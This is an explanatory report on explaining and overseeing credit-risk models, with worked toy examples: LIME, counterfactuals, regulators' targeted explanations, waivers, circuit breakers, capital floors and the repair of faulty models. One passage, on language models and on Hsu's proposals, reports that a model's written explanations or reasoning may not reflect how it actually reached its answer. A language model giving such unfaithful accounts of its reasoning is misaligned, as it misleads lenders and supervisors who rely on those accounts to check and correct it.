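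In the toy example, the altered cases are the other three rows of the table of PDs. Suppose each change to the borrower's data halves the weight. The borrower then has a weight of 1, the two cases with one problem ½ each, and the case with neither ¼. The best additive model attributes 4 percentage points to debt and 3 to the missed payment. The model estimates the borrower's PD at about 9.7 per cent, close to the true 10, but puts the safest group at 2.7 per cent instead of 4.

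The result depends on how quickly the weights fall. If they fall very steeply, LIME gives almost 5 points to debt and almost 4 to the missed payment, which is about how much the PD would fall if that problem alone disappeared. If all four cases count equally, LIME gives 3.5 and 2.5, as SHAP does with the safest group as its baseline. Lundberg and Lee found more generally that this kind of regression produces Shapley values under one particular set of weights, which forces the simple model to match the network exactly for both the baseline and the borrower.

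Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a model may be so non-linear, even for cases similar to the borrower's, that no linear explanation is faithful. They propose measuring how well the simple model fits the altered cases and showing the user the result.

The best evidence in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, comes from text rather than credit. A model trained to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity classified about 94 per cent of the test cases correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in the message headers. In the training data, 99 per cent of the messages containing that word were about atheism. The model had learned a quirk of the dataset, and the test could not expose it because the test cases had the same quirk. A credit model could go wrong in a similar way if its training data included a code that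 staff enter only after a borrower has defaulted. A validator who saw that code at the top of an explanation would know to remove it.

### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

A counterfactual explanation tells applicants what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for applicants rather than validators. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change before applying again, and argued that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic.

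The method leaves the model f as it is and searches for an altered application x′ that gets the desired output y′ while staying as close as possible to the real application x:

min_{x′} max_λ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output that misses the target. The computer keeps raising its weight, λ, until the output is close enough. The second term measures the size of the change:

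d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much that input usually varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in years at the same address. Minimizing this distance also tends to change only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a PD above 8 per cent. The toy borrower, at 10 per cent, would be approved with either low debt (5 per cent) or no missed payment (6 per cent). Nobody can undo a missed payment, so the more useful explanation is: "We refused your application because you have high debt and recently missed a payment. With low debt, we would have approved it." Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals where they would help, and considering which facts a person can change.

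They tried the method on a neural network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. With a cruder measure of distance, the method produced nonsensical results, including an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the measure above, it changed only the exam score for the white students in their examples, but changed both the score and the race for the black students. The changes to race revealed that the network lowered its predictions for black students. The white students' explanations did not show this, so someone checking for discrimination would have to look at explanations for both groups.

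Counterfactual explanations treat every input as if it could change on its own. But an applicant who pays off a debt from savings also has less in savings, which may affect the model's decision too. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such connections because models of cause and effect are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. A counterfactual therefore accurately describes the model at the time of the decision but does not guarantee that the next application will succeed.

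### Why one method may not be enough

The three methods give the same borrower quite different figures:

| Method | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with the safest group | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| SHAP, compared with the average borrower | 2.125 points | 1.625 points |
| LIME, with each change halving the weight | 4 points | 3 points |
| Fall in PD if only that problem disappears | 5 points | 4 points |

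All the rows describe the same network, and the figures differ because each method makes a different comparison. The last row is the most useful for an applicant who wants to know what to change, while the second is better for a supervisor asking why this borrower's PD is above average. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that a single method may not be informative enough for a complex model, and that supervisors may need to require several methods to serve people with different needs.

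Risk.net's article *No silver bullet for AI explainability* describes how Ksenia Ponomareva and Simone Caenazzo of Riskcare applied three techniques to a neural network that predicted credit card defaults. The first estimated how much each input contributed to the output, and gender, education and marital status were significant. The second measured how the output changed when an input changed, and late payments had a particularly strong effect. The third recorded which paths through the network were most active, which gave some indication of whether it grouped applicants consistently. A bank that used only the second technique might have concluded that the predictions depended mainly on late payments. It could have missed the role of gender and marital status, on which US law forbids lenders to discriminate.

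A choice of methods also gives the lender some room to pick the most convenient answer. The validator can prevent this by settling the method, baseline and weights before anyone sees the results. Even then, agreement between methods would not prove that the explanation is faithful, so faithfulness needs to be tested separately.

### Asking about the likely problem

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that a regulator gains most from demanding an explanation that focuses on where the lender's interests are likely to differ from the regulator's. In their analysis, such an explanation usually works better than either a general summary of the model or a ban on complex models.

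In their mathematical model, a lender chooses a scoring function f(x) that predicts repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator would prefer a somewhat different function, f^P(x), perhaps because it wants smaller gaps between ethnic groups. It cannot read the lender's function in full. It sees only a linear regression of the scores on a few variables, x_S, but it can tell the lender what the coefficients of that regression must be. The lender's best response is:

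f̂(x) = x_S′β^P + r(x)

The regulator controls the first term through the coefficients β^P. The second term, r(x), is the part of the lender's preferred function that the regression does not capture, and the lender keeps it unchanged.

The regulator's alternative is to ban complex models and dictate a simple formula. When the two sides disagree about the ideal function, allowing complex models is better for the regulator exactly when:

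min_β E[(f(x) − f^P(x) − x_S′β)²] < min_β E[(f^P(x) − x_S′β)²]

The left side is the part of the disagreement that a few variables cannot capture, and that the regulator therefore cannot correct. The right side is the accuracy the regulator would lose, by its own standards, if it approximated its ideal function with only a few variables. The two sides may use different variables. A ban is therefore worthwhile only if the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or if a simple formula would be nearly as good.

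The left side also shows that the regulator should ask about the variables that best predict the disagreement, even if they reveal little about the rest of the model. In one of the paper's examples, having a home-equity credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a downturn. A general summary might concentrate on past defaults, which explain more of the variation in scores, but a regulator worried about downturns should ask about the credit line.

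Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 518 variables to predict whether each person would default within two years, and approved everyone with at least an 85 per cent chance of repaying. Ethnic minority status was estimated from names and addresses and was not used directly in the scores. The simple formulas and the explanations each had five variables. The table gives the difference in approval rates between the majority and minority groups, and the average squared error of the predictions on files not used to train the trees.

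| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees without limits | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple formula, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple formula, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Boosted trees, limits on a general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, limits on a targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted explanation almost closed the gap while leaving the trees more accurate than either simple formula. It worked better than the general explanation because it included the borrower's average card limit and habits of card use, which are more closely related to the differences between groups. The general explanation concentrated on past trouble with debt, which predicts default.

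In a second test, the regulator cared only about a downturn in which a separate sample of 50,000 people, all recently refused a card, would default. The error in that downturn was 0.1778 for the trees without limits, 0.1752 for the regulator's simple formula and 0.1555 for the trees with a targeted explanation. The trees with a general explanation did almost as well, at 0.1564, because both kinds of explanation relied on similar facts about past credit trouble. The lender gains in this test only if the alternative is a formula the regulator dictates. Under the lender's own weighting of good and bad times, the error is about 0.131 with the targeted explanation, 0.142 with the regulator's formula and 0.123 with a five-variable formula the lender chooses.

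These results are weaker evidence against readable models than they first appear. The simple formulas used five variables, while the trees used 518. A linear regression on all 518 had an error of 0.0959, so about 85 per cent of the trees' advantage over the lender's simple formula came from the extra variables and the rest from the more complex kind of model. The study did not test the kind of additive model that supporters of readable models now recommend. It also gives little reason to use a neural network, since the better of the two it tried had an error of 0.0950, only slightly lower than the linear regression's.

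The case for targeted explanations would also apply to a readable model with hundreds of terms, so it doesn't depend on that comparison. But the regulator has to know what it is looking for. In the mathematical model, the regulator knows the data and its own ideal function, and the lender wants accuracy and isn't trying to evade the rules. A real supervisor may have neither advantage. An explanation aimed at ethnic disparities could also miss an unrelated fault, such as a data error that makes the PD too low for self-employed borrowers.

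Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) argue in *Regulating Algorithms* that a supervisor can examine a credit model after training but before the lender uses it, which is rarely possible with a loan officer's judgement. The supervisor can then prevent harm instead of punishing it afterwards, and can judge the lender's own choices rather than a rise in defaults that may be bad luck. These checks can be expensive because they may require access to the training data and staff who can evaluate a complex model. A supervisor with few resources could wait until the results look suspicious before examining how the lender built the model.

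### Looking inside language models

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals work by comparing a model's outputs for different inputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the calculations inside a network. Most of this research concerns large language models. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, divides the work into the search for features, which are patterns of internal activity that people can name, and the search for circuits, which are groups of features that work together.

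An attribution graph maps these steps for a single prompt, from its words to the answer. It shows which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the next. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work from March 2025 in which researchers used such graphs to partly trace how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku turned a prompt into a response. If a lender used a language model to summarise loan applications, such a graph might show that the model had inferred an applicant's ethnic origin from their name and used that inference. Methods that only compare outputs could show that the name mattered, but not what the model had inferred from it.

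Financial uses of mechanistic interpretability are still experimental. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat, 2025) applied it to trading, sentiment analysis, bias and the detection of false statements. The paper describes this as the first known work of its kind in finance and notes that the approach is not yet widely adopted. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists a November 2025 study that looked inside the language model Qwen2.5 for the source of positional bias in financial decisions, which is a tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list.

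None of this yet lets a bank validate a credit model. An attribution graph covers one prompt and only part of the calculation, whereas a validator needs to know how a model treats a whole loan book. The research also concerns models that process text, while most credit models use tables of figures. Language models can explain their answers, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A lender that asked a language model why it had rated an applicant as risky could therefore get a convincing reply that did not give the real reasons for the rating.

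## The case for relying on tested performance and limits on use

Readable models and added explanations are both meant to show how a model reaches its output. Supporters of a third view think a bank can manage without that knowledge if it tests the model's results thoroughly, uses the model only for the decisions it has tested, and limits the damage when the model fails. They point out that people already trust loan officers and medicines on much the same terms.

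### Loan officers and medicines

A loan officer who refuses a shop owner can give a reason, but nobody can check whether it was the real one. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a similar point about doctors. They often treat patients who differ from those in clinical trials, and judge from experience how much the difference matters. Colleagues may not know what that judgement is based on, or whether equally qualified doctors would agree with it. People can at least measure a computer model's accuracy and improve it.

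The comparison with human judgement, which is also opaque, supports opaque models less than it seems to. A loan officer's mistakes affect one set of customers, and other officers make different mistakes, whereas a faulty model repeats the same mistake across the whole loan book. A neural network also often replaces a scorecard rather than a person. The opacity of human judgement is a reason not to reject a model merely for being opaque, but it doesn't justify preferring an opaque model to a readable one.

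London argues, mainly from medical treatments, that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still unsure how it stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. London concludes that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would harm patients.

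London would still have regulators limit each opaque model to specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers should look for conditions in which the model becomes inaccurate, and compare it with current practice in trials before doctors rely on it.

A well-known case shows why it matters to restrict a model to specific tasks. A neural network trained on pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. London argues that the network was right about patients who would receive the usual care, and that it would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needed intensive care.

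A lender could make the same mistake. Suppose it has given people with a past bankruptcy only small loans with a guarantor, and nearly all of them repaid. A network trained on those loans could learn that a past bankruptcy means low risk. Its predictions would hold while the lender kept to that policy, but would fail if the lender used them to offer the same people large loans without a guarantor. London's rule would forbid using the predictions for those larger loans. But someone has to realise that the old policy shaped the data, and a readable model would make that easier by showing a curve on which bankruptcy lowers the PD.

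### Trials in medicine and in lending

A randomised trial assigns patients to a treatment by chance, so a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment. Lenders mostly lack this kind of evidence. They see how an applicant repays only if the loan is approved, so their records contain little information about how the people they refused would have repaid.

Lenders could run more trials than they do. A bank could assign applicants at random to the network or to its existing scorecard, then compare the losses. It could also approve a random sample of the applicants the network would refuse. If it lends £10,000 each to 500 such applicants, each with a 10 per cent probability of default, and recovers half of each defaulted loan, it should expect to lose £250,000 before counting the interest it earns. A large bank can afford that, but about 50 borrowers would default on loans the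 bank would normally have refused.

A trial also tests a credit model only under the economic conditions of the time. A recession does not change whether aspirin works, but a credit model that did well when jobs were plentiful may not work in one. A mortgage lender that finished a successful trial in 2006 would have learned little about how its model would perform in 2008.

Lenders also know more about default than doctors knew about lithium, enough to impose monotonic constraints on their models. London's argument is strongest where such knowledge is missing. In credit, it supports testing a model in addition to checking it against expert knowledge, but not replacing those checks.

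Opinion in medicine is also divided. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. If lenders applied the same distinction, they would need more justification for an opaque model that approves small loans automatically than for one that advises a loan officer.

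### What a ban would cost

The toy example shows how a ban could hurt borrowers. Suppose the ban left the bank with the additive scorecard, which gives people with high debt and a clean payment record a PD of 6.75 per cent instead of 6. With a cut-off of 6.5 per cent, the bank would wrongly refuse that whole group, a quarter of all applicants. If it instead accepted everyone and priced each £10,000 loan by its expected loss, again assuming it recovers half after a default, it would overcharge this group by £37.50 a year and undercharge the riskiest group by the same amount.

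Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that prohibiting clearly better models could work against financial stability by keeping banks and insurers from managing their risks well and serving customers better. They do not estimate the size of these effects. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, believes that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, welcomed an international consultation's recognition that not adopting AI may itself create risks (GFMA 2026).

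This argument assumes that the opaque model performs better than a readable one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note the view of Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. In the toy example, adding one line to the scorecard removes the whole loss caused by the ban. The argument therefore applies only where a bank has seriously tried to build a readable model and the result is still worse.

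### A conditional waiver

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for themselves and not for the Bank for International Settlements, look for a middle way. They begin with a modest suggestion from the European Banking Authority that banks avoid unnecessary complexity. Developers might have to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on challenger models in scenarios with very different inputs.

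They then propose a waiver for complex models that do not fully meet a supervisor's explainability standards. To qualify, a model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, more traditional ones, and its shortfall against the standards would have to be limited. The supervisor would also consider how risky the model's use was.

They do not say how much better the model must be, or how large a shortfall still counts as limited. The shortfall is especially hard to judge because, as they acknowledge, there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. The limit also makes their position more cautious than London's, because a large network that nobody could usefully explain might not qualify, however well it predicted defaults.

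A bank with a waiver would need safeguards in return:

- frequent tests of whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, including tests by third parties
- ongoing monitoring of the outputs
- stronger risk management, data governance and human oversight
- circuit breakers, which halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations
- readiness to stop using the model quickly once a relevant flaw appears, if its use could seriously affect customers or the bank's soundness

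Once trained, an ordinary credit network gives the same PD whenever it receives the same application, so running it twice is a weak test of repeatability. A harder test is to retrain it from different random starting weights. If one version gives a borrower a PD of 7 per cent and another gives 9 per cent, approval under an 8 per cent cut-off depends on those random weights. Even if all versions agree, they may have learned the same error from the data.

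A circuit breaker can work without anyone understanding the network. Suppose a software fault deletes all records of missed payments, so the toy network treats every borrower as having a clean record. Borrowers with both problems now get a PD of 6 per cent instead of 10. If the four groups are equal in size and the lender refuses anyone with a PD above 8 per cent, the refusal rate falls from 25 per cent to zero. A circuit breaker on the refusal rate would stop the model within hours, long before the new loans could default.

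International regulators have also considered accepting other controls in place of explainability. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation across countries, consulted on sound practices for AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), firms should adopt more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or consider compensating controls. The strength of these controls could depend on the harm a failure would cause rather than on how advanced the technology is. US examiners may take this approach, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

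### Alarms that stay silent

Monitoring detects a fault only if it shows up in something the bank has chosen to measure. Suppose the same software fault affects only applications from one broker, who brings in 2 per cent of the bank's customers. If that broker's customers resemble the rest, the overall refusal rate falls from 25 per cent to 24.5, and the average PD falls by 0.025 percentage points. Changes that small happen all the time. The bank would catch the fault if it had set an alarm on each broker's refusal rate.

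Supporters of opaque models can fairly reply that a scorecard would have received the same faulty data, so banks need good monitoring whichever model they use. A readable model has more of an advantage when the error is in the model itself, because the bank can use it to see which borrowers to watch.

Human reviewers cannot catch every error that a model fails to flag. A loan officer who sees only a 6 per cent probability of default has no reason to think it should be 10 per cent. There may also be too many decisions for people to check. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's advice on overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

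### What happens after the model stops

A bank that switches off its credit model still has to decide applications. If the model handled 2,000 a day and a person needs half an hour for each, the bank would need more than 130 loan officers working full days to replace it. Few banks have that many people to spare, so the realistic fallback is usually another model, such as the old scorecard.

That scorecard has to be ready. If the bank retired it three years earlier, its estimates may be out of date and the bank may no longer collect all its inputs. The bank can avoid this by running the scorecard every day as a challenger, but it should still rehearse the switch. Certavixx Technologies told the FSB that good controls elsewhere cannot make up for an emergency stop that nobody has tested. Under the insurance supervisors' guidance, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, insurers should similarly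 ensure that a system can "fail safely" or pass the case to a person when conditions are new or unexpected.

The waiver is available only to models that are much better than simpler ones, so a simple fallback will usually be much worse than the model it replaces. The more a bank gains from the network, the more tempted its managers will be to wait for further evidence before stopping it.

A fallback may only have to last a few weeks, however, and the bank can use it cautiously. In the toy example, the additive scorecard refuses the same people as the network when the cut-off is 8 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to 6 per cent would give the bank a margin for error, but would raise refusals from a quarter of applicants to half. If many banks did this at the start of a recession, people would find it harder to borrow just when more of them needed to. Stopping the model also leaves the loans it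 has already approved on the books at the wrong price.

### A floor under capital

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find opaque models harder to accommodate when banks use them to meet regulatory requirements, such as calculating minimum capital. If supervisors forbade this use, banks would have less incentive to develop models that might manage risk well. As a compromise, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing such models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or applying a stricter output floor than Basel III sets for traditional internal models.

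An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and other assets scaled up or down for risk. A bank can calculate its total risk-weighted assets using weights set by regulators, known as the standardised approach, or using its own approved models. Once fully in force, the Basel III floor requires the bank's total to be at least 72.5 per cent of the total under the standardised approach.

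Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of £100 million under the standardised approach and £60 million when calculated with its network. The table uses the basic minimum capital requirement of 8 per cent and, as an example of a stricter floor, 85 per cent.

| Calculation | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a floor | £60m | £4.8m |
| Network with the Basel III floor | £72.5m | £5.8m |
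| Network with an 85 per cent floor | £85m | £6.8m |
| Standardised approach | £100m | £8m |

If the network is wrong and the true figure is £90 million, the bank needs £7.2 million of capital. Without a floor it is £2.4 million short. The Basel III floor reduces the shortfall to £1.4 million and the stricter one to £0.4 million, even if nobody ever finds the error. If the network is right, the stricter floor makes the bank hold £2 million more than the risk requires.

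The floor's effect depends on which assets it covers. The Basel III floor applies to the bank's total. Suppose this bank also has other assets that come to £200 million under both methods. Its modelled total is then £260 million, which is above both the 72.5 per cent floor of £217.5 million and an 85 per cent floor of £255 million. Neither floor would add capital to correct for the network's error. A separate floor for the network's own loans would add it, and the proposal's wording suggests such a floor, because it refers to the risk weights that such models produce. The bank would still charge too little for its loans, because an output floor does not correct the PDs.

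### Judging decisions instead of inner workings

Michael Hsu ran the OCC, the supervisor of US national banks, as acting comptroller from May 2021 to February 2025. In *AI Actionability Over Interpretability*, Hsu (2025) proposes that banks stop trying to understand AI models the way they understand conventional ones, and instead organise their use of AI so that people can fix what goes wrong. The proposal is about generative AI, mainly language models, rather than the networks that estimate probabilities of default.

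Understanding a model helps a bank repair it. *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math* gives the example of a value-at-risk model, which estimates how much a bank could lose on its trading. When the estimates prove wrong, staff can trace the failure to a particular part, such as out-of-date market data, and fix it. Hsu argues in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* that this ability to make repairs is what creates trust. Nobody can yet trace a language model's failures in the same way, so banks should look for other ways to find out what needs fixing.

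One way to make a language model's work easier to check is to divide a task into small steps. To assess whether a transaction looks like money laundering, a bank could give the model ten instructions in turn rather than a single question. The model would summarise the transaction, mark each warning sign as true or false, list missing facts about the customer, and only then recommend what to do. Staff can check the result of every step and rewrite the instruction that caused a mistake.

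Hsu also suggests reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer and, where several AI agents work together, recording what each one does. Hsu accepts that written reasoning can be unfaithful, that long chains of instructions can be fragile, and that records of agents' work may be incomplete. MSP Advisory, in its reply to the FSB's consultation, recommended treating written reasoning as "unverified self-report", useful in an investigation but not as proof.

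Dividing a process into steps that can be checked separately only partly works for credit models. A lender that uses a language model to read payslips could have it extract the income, then compare the figure with the applicant's bank statements. A misread payslip would show up before it affected the decision. But the network that turns the checked data into a probability of default does so in a single calculation, with no intermediate result that a loan officer could recognise as wrong. Checking each step can show that the network caused an error, but not what inside the network caused it.

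In an essay published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu recommends closer scrutiny of riskier uses and running a second AI model alongside the first. He also argues that waiting to adopt a technology can become imprudent, as it did for banks that were slow to adopt digital technology, and that this may now be true of AI. The conference OSFF London lists Hsu as a policy adviser to Anthropic, which sells language models, so he has an interest in the question. The US agencies have not settled the matter, since their April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

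Hsu also concedes that a lack of interpretability can make it harder to improve and repair a model that makes mistakes. A bank that relies on tested performance may therefore know that its credit network has failed, and have stopped it in time, without knowing what to change before using it again.

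## Whether a faulty model can be repaired when its reasoning cannot be traced

A bank can switch off a faulty network without understanding it, but must do much more before using it again. Remediation means detecting the fault, finding its cause, limiting the harm, repairing the model, proving that the repair works and compensating customers. Opacity makes some of these steps much harder but barely affects others.

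### Detecting the fault

Suppose a network gives each of 10,000 borrowers a probability of default (PD) of 4 per cent. The bank expects 400 defaults within the year, but 600 borrowers default. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the count by more than about 40. The bank needs only a list of PDs and a list of defaults to detect this kind of fault, so detecting it is no harder with a network than with a scorecard.

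The total does not show where the extra defaults come from. In this example, 2,000 of the borrowers had a true PD of 14 per cent and accounted for 280 defaults. The other 8,000 had a PD of 4 per cent, as the network predicted, and accounted for 320.

The bank would notice the fault sooner if it tracked missed payments in the first few months. With a readable model, a validator might spot an implausible curve before the bank made any loans. A model that is too strict is harder to catch, because the people it wrongly refuses never appear in the default figures.

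### Four possible causes

Suppose the 2,000 affected borrowers all came through one broker. At least four different faults could have produced the same 600 defaults:

- **A changed applicant pool.** The broker began sending people who had just borrowed from several other lenders, and those debts had not yet reached the bank's data.
- **A changed link between inputs and default.** Interest rates rose, and the broker's customers mostly had variable-rate mortgages. Applications that used to mean a 4 per cent risk now mean 14 per cent.
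- **A broken data feed.** The broker's software started sending the whole household's income in the field for the applicant's own income.
- **A learned shortcut.** In the training years the broker sent only long-standing customers of the bank, so the network learned to treat the broker's code as a sign of safety.

A change in the pool of applicants does not cause this error by itself, because if the network were right about every kind of borrower, its average PD would rise when riskier people applied. The error occurs only if the new applicants are unlike anyone in the training data or differ in something the bank does not record. A change in the link between borrowers' characteristics and default can also make PDs too high. During the pandemic, payment holidays and state support kept many people who had lost their jobs from defaulting, which a model trained on earlier recessions would not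 have predicted.

| Cause | A check that can reveal it | Does opacity get in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed applicant pool | Compare the inputs of new and past applicants | No |
| Changed link | Compare the default rates of similar borrowers in different years | Very little |
| Broken data feed | Compare the stored inputs with the original documents | No |
| Learned shortcut | Change the suspect input and see whether the PD moves | Yes, because someone has to suspect that input first |

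The right repair depends on the cause. If a data feed broke, the network may be sound, and retraining it on the corrupted records would teach it the error. If the relationship between the inputs and the outcomes changed, retraining on newer data should help. If the network learned a shortcut, retraining it on the same data may produce the same shortcut.

Whether a faulty model can be repaired without tracing its reasoning depends on the kind of failure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In a structural failure, the training data reward the wrong rule. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious marks, and any network that classified those photographs as accurately as possible would have used the ink. In the other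 kind, which they call underspecification, a sound rule and a shortcut fit the data equally well, and accidents such as the random starting weights determine which one the network learns.

A bank can test which case applies by training ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights, known as seeds, and comparing the PDs they give the 2,000 borrowers. If all ten give about 4 per cent, the problem probably lies in the data or the choice of inputs, and another round of training won't fix it. If some give 4 per cent and others 14, both answers fit the data, and the bank can look for a version without the fault. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of variation in networks for images, language and health records, but they did not test credit models.

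### Searching for the affected group

To find the affected borrowers, the bank can group the loans by any attribute it has recorded and compare default rates, without examining the model's internal workings. In the table, three-quarters of the affected borrowers live in the north, and they are spread evenly across age groups.

| Division | Group | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
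| By broker | The one broker | 2,000 | 280 | 14% |
| By broker | All others | 8,000 | 320 | 4% |
| By region | North | 5,000 | 350 | 7% |
| By region | South | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| By age | Under 40 | 5,000 | 300 | 6% |
| By age | 40 and over | 5,000 | 300 | 6% |

If the bank records the broker, it finds the group at once. If it records only the region, the pattern it finds is misleading, because raising every northern PD to 7 per cent would overcharge 3,500 people whose true risk is 4 per cent and would still be far too low for the other 1,500. If it records only age, it does not find the group at all. A readable model trained on the same records would not reveal a missing variable either.

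A fault can also affect only people who have two characteristics at once. Suppose the affected borrowers are those who are both self-employed and new to the bank. The full 14 per cent default rate then appears only among people with both characteristics, while the rate is 9 per cent among all 4,000 self-employed people and 8 per cent among all 5,000 new customers.

Trying every combination, however, produces false alarms. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each borrower, there are 4,950 pairs to check. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 250 pairs will look faulty even if none are. The bank can guard against this by searching one half of the loans and checking any suspicious group in the other half. The second half would contain about 1,000 of the broker's loans, with 140 defaults where the network predicted 40, so the bank could be confident that it had found a real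 fault.

A validator who can read the model has fewer possible causes of a fault to investigate. If a scorecard lowers the estimated risk for applications from a particular broker, the validator can see that and ask why. With a neural network, the validator has to think of changing the broker's code on some applications and rerunning them, or hope that an explanation method ranks the code highly.

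### What an overlay corrects

The bank can apply an overlay before it knows the cause. Multiplying every PD by 1.5 raises them all from 4 to 6 per cent and brings the expected number of defaults to 600. The table shows how the price of a £10,000 loan changes if the bank charges for its expected loss and recovers half of the loan after a default.

| Borrowers | Number | True PD | PD after the overlay | Error in the yearly charge |
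|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 8,000 | 4% | 6% | £100 too much |
| Affected | 2,000 | 14% | 6% | £400 too little |

The bank overcharges the first group by £800,000 in total and undercharges the second by the same amount. Its provisions for the whole portfolio may be about right, which is a good reason to apply the overlay quickly. But if it refuses applicants with an estimated PD above 8 per cent, it will keep lending to people whose true PD is 14 per cent.

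The overlay also becomes less accurate as customers react to it. Suppose 2,000 of the overcharged borrowers move to a cheaper lender. The bank is left with 6,000 loans that default at 4 per cent and 2,000 that default at 14 per cent, an average of 6.5 per cent. Its corrected PDs are too low again, and a larger overlay would drive away more of its safest customers.

If the bank knows that the error affects the broker's customers, it can multiply their predicted probabilities of default (PDs) by 3.5 and leave everyone else's unchanged. This correction is accurate even if nobody knows why the network made the error. Opacity therefore matters little for containing the harm, provided the bank can identify the customers affected.

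### Recalibration

A more lasting repair is to recalibrate the model, which means changing how it converts its scores into probabilities. One common method, Platt scaling, uses the formula:

p_new = 1 / (1 + exp(A·p_old + B))

The computer chooses A and B so that the new PDs fit recent outcomes. Like an overlay, the formula uses only the old PD, so all 10,000 borrowers in the example, who started at 4 per cent, end up at the same new figure. Recalibration is the right repair when defaults have risen for everyone with a given score, but it cannot separate the broker's customers from the rest.

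Recalibrating can also change which borrowers a bank approves, as *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) found on nine credit datasets. The study trained up to 20 models on each dataset, including boosted trees and neural networks, and kept those whose AUC was within 5 per cent of the best. Their rate of disagreement with the best model about individual borrowers was close to zero where the models were confident and reached 50 to 80 per cent near the cut-off.

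Recalibration made the models agree more on five datasets where their probabilities were clearly off. Averaged over all nine datasets, disagreement about people with the rarer outcome, usually default, fell from 13.8 per cent to between 8.4 and 9.8 per cent, depending on the method. But on two small datasets, with 1,000 and 1,319 records, the models were already well calibrated, and recalibrating them made both the probabilities and the disagreement worse. Only 200 to 264 records were available for recalibration, so the more flexible methods fitted noise.

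The disagreement is probably higher than a bank would see, because a 5 per cent gap in AUC is large in credit scoring and Cavus used a cut-off of 50 per cent, whereas a lender would normally refuse people at a much lower probability of default. The warning about small samples still applies to a bank that has found a fault in a small group and has only a few hundred outcomes to correct it with.

### How Upstart explained its model's caution

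Upstart, a US company whose models assess loan applications for banks and investors, reported in November 2025 that it had repaired their calibration. Over the summer the models had responded to signs of economic stress by approving fewer people and raising interest rates. Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) shows that the conversion rate, roughly the share of applications that end in a loan, fell from 23.9 to 20.6 per cent in a quarter, while applications rose by more than 30 per cent. At the earlier rate the company would have made about 69,000 more loans than the 428,000 it made.

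In the results announcement from Upstart (2025), chief executive Dave Girouard said that the platform was "performing exactly as designed". On the call, he suggested that the model was "maybe overreacting", but argued that this was better than underreacting. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed the episode partly to the outside world and partly to the model's design and "sampling variance", meaning chance differences between the samples of data it learns from. He did not say in his prepared remarks how much each cause had contributed. He expected changes to the calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion that calibration had caused.

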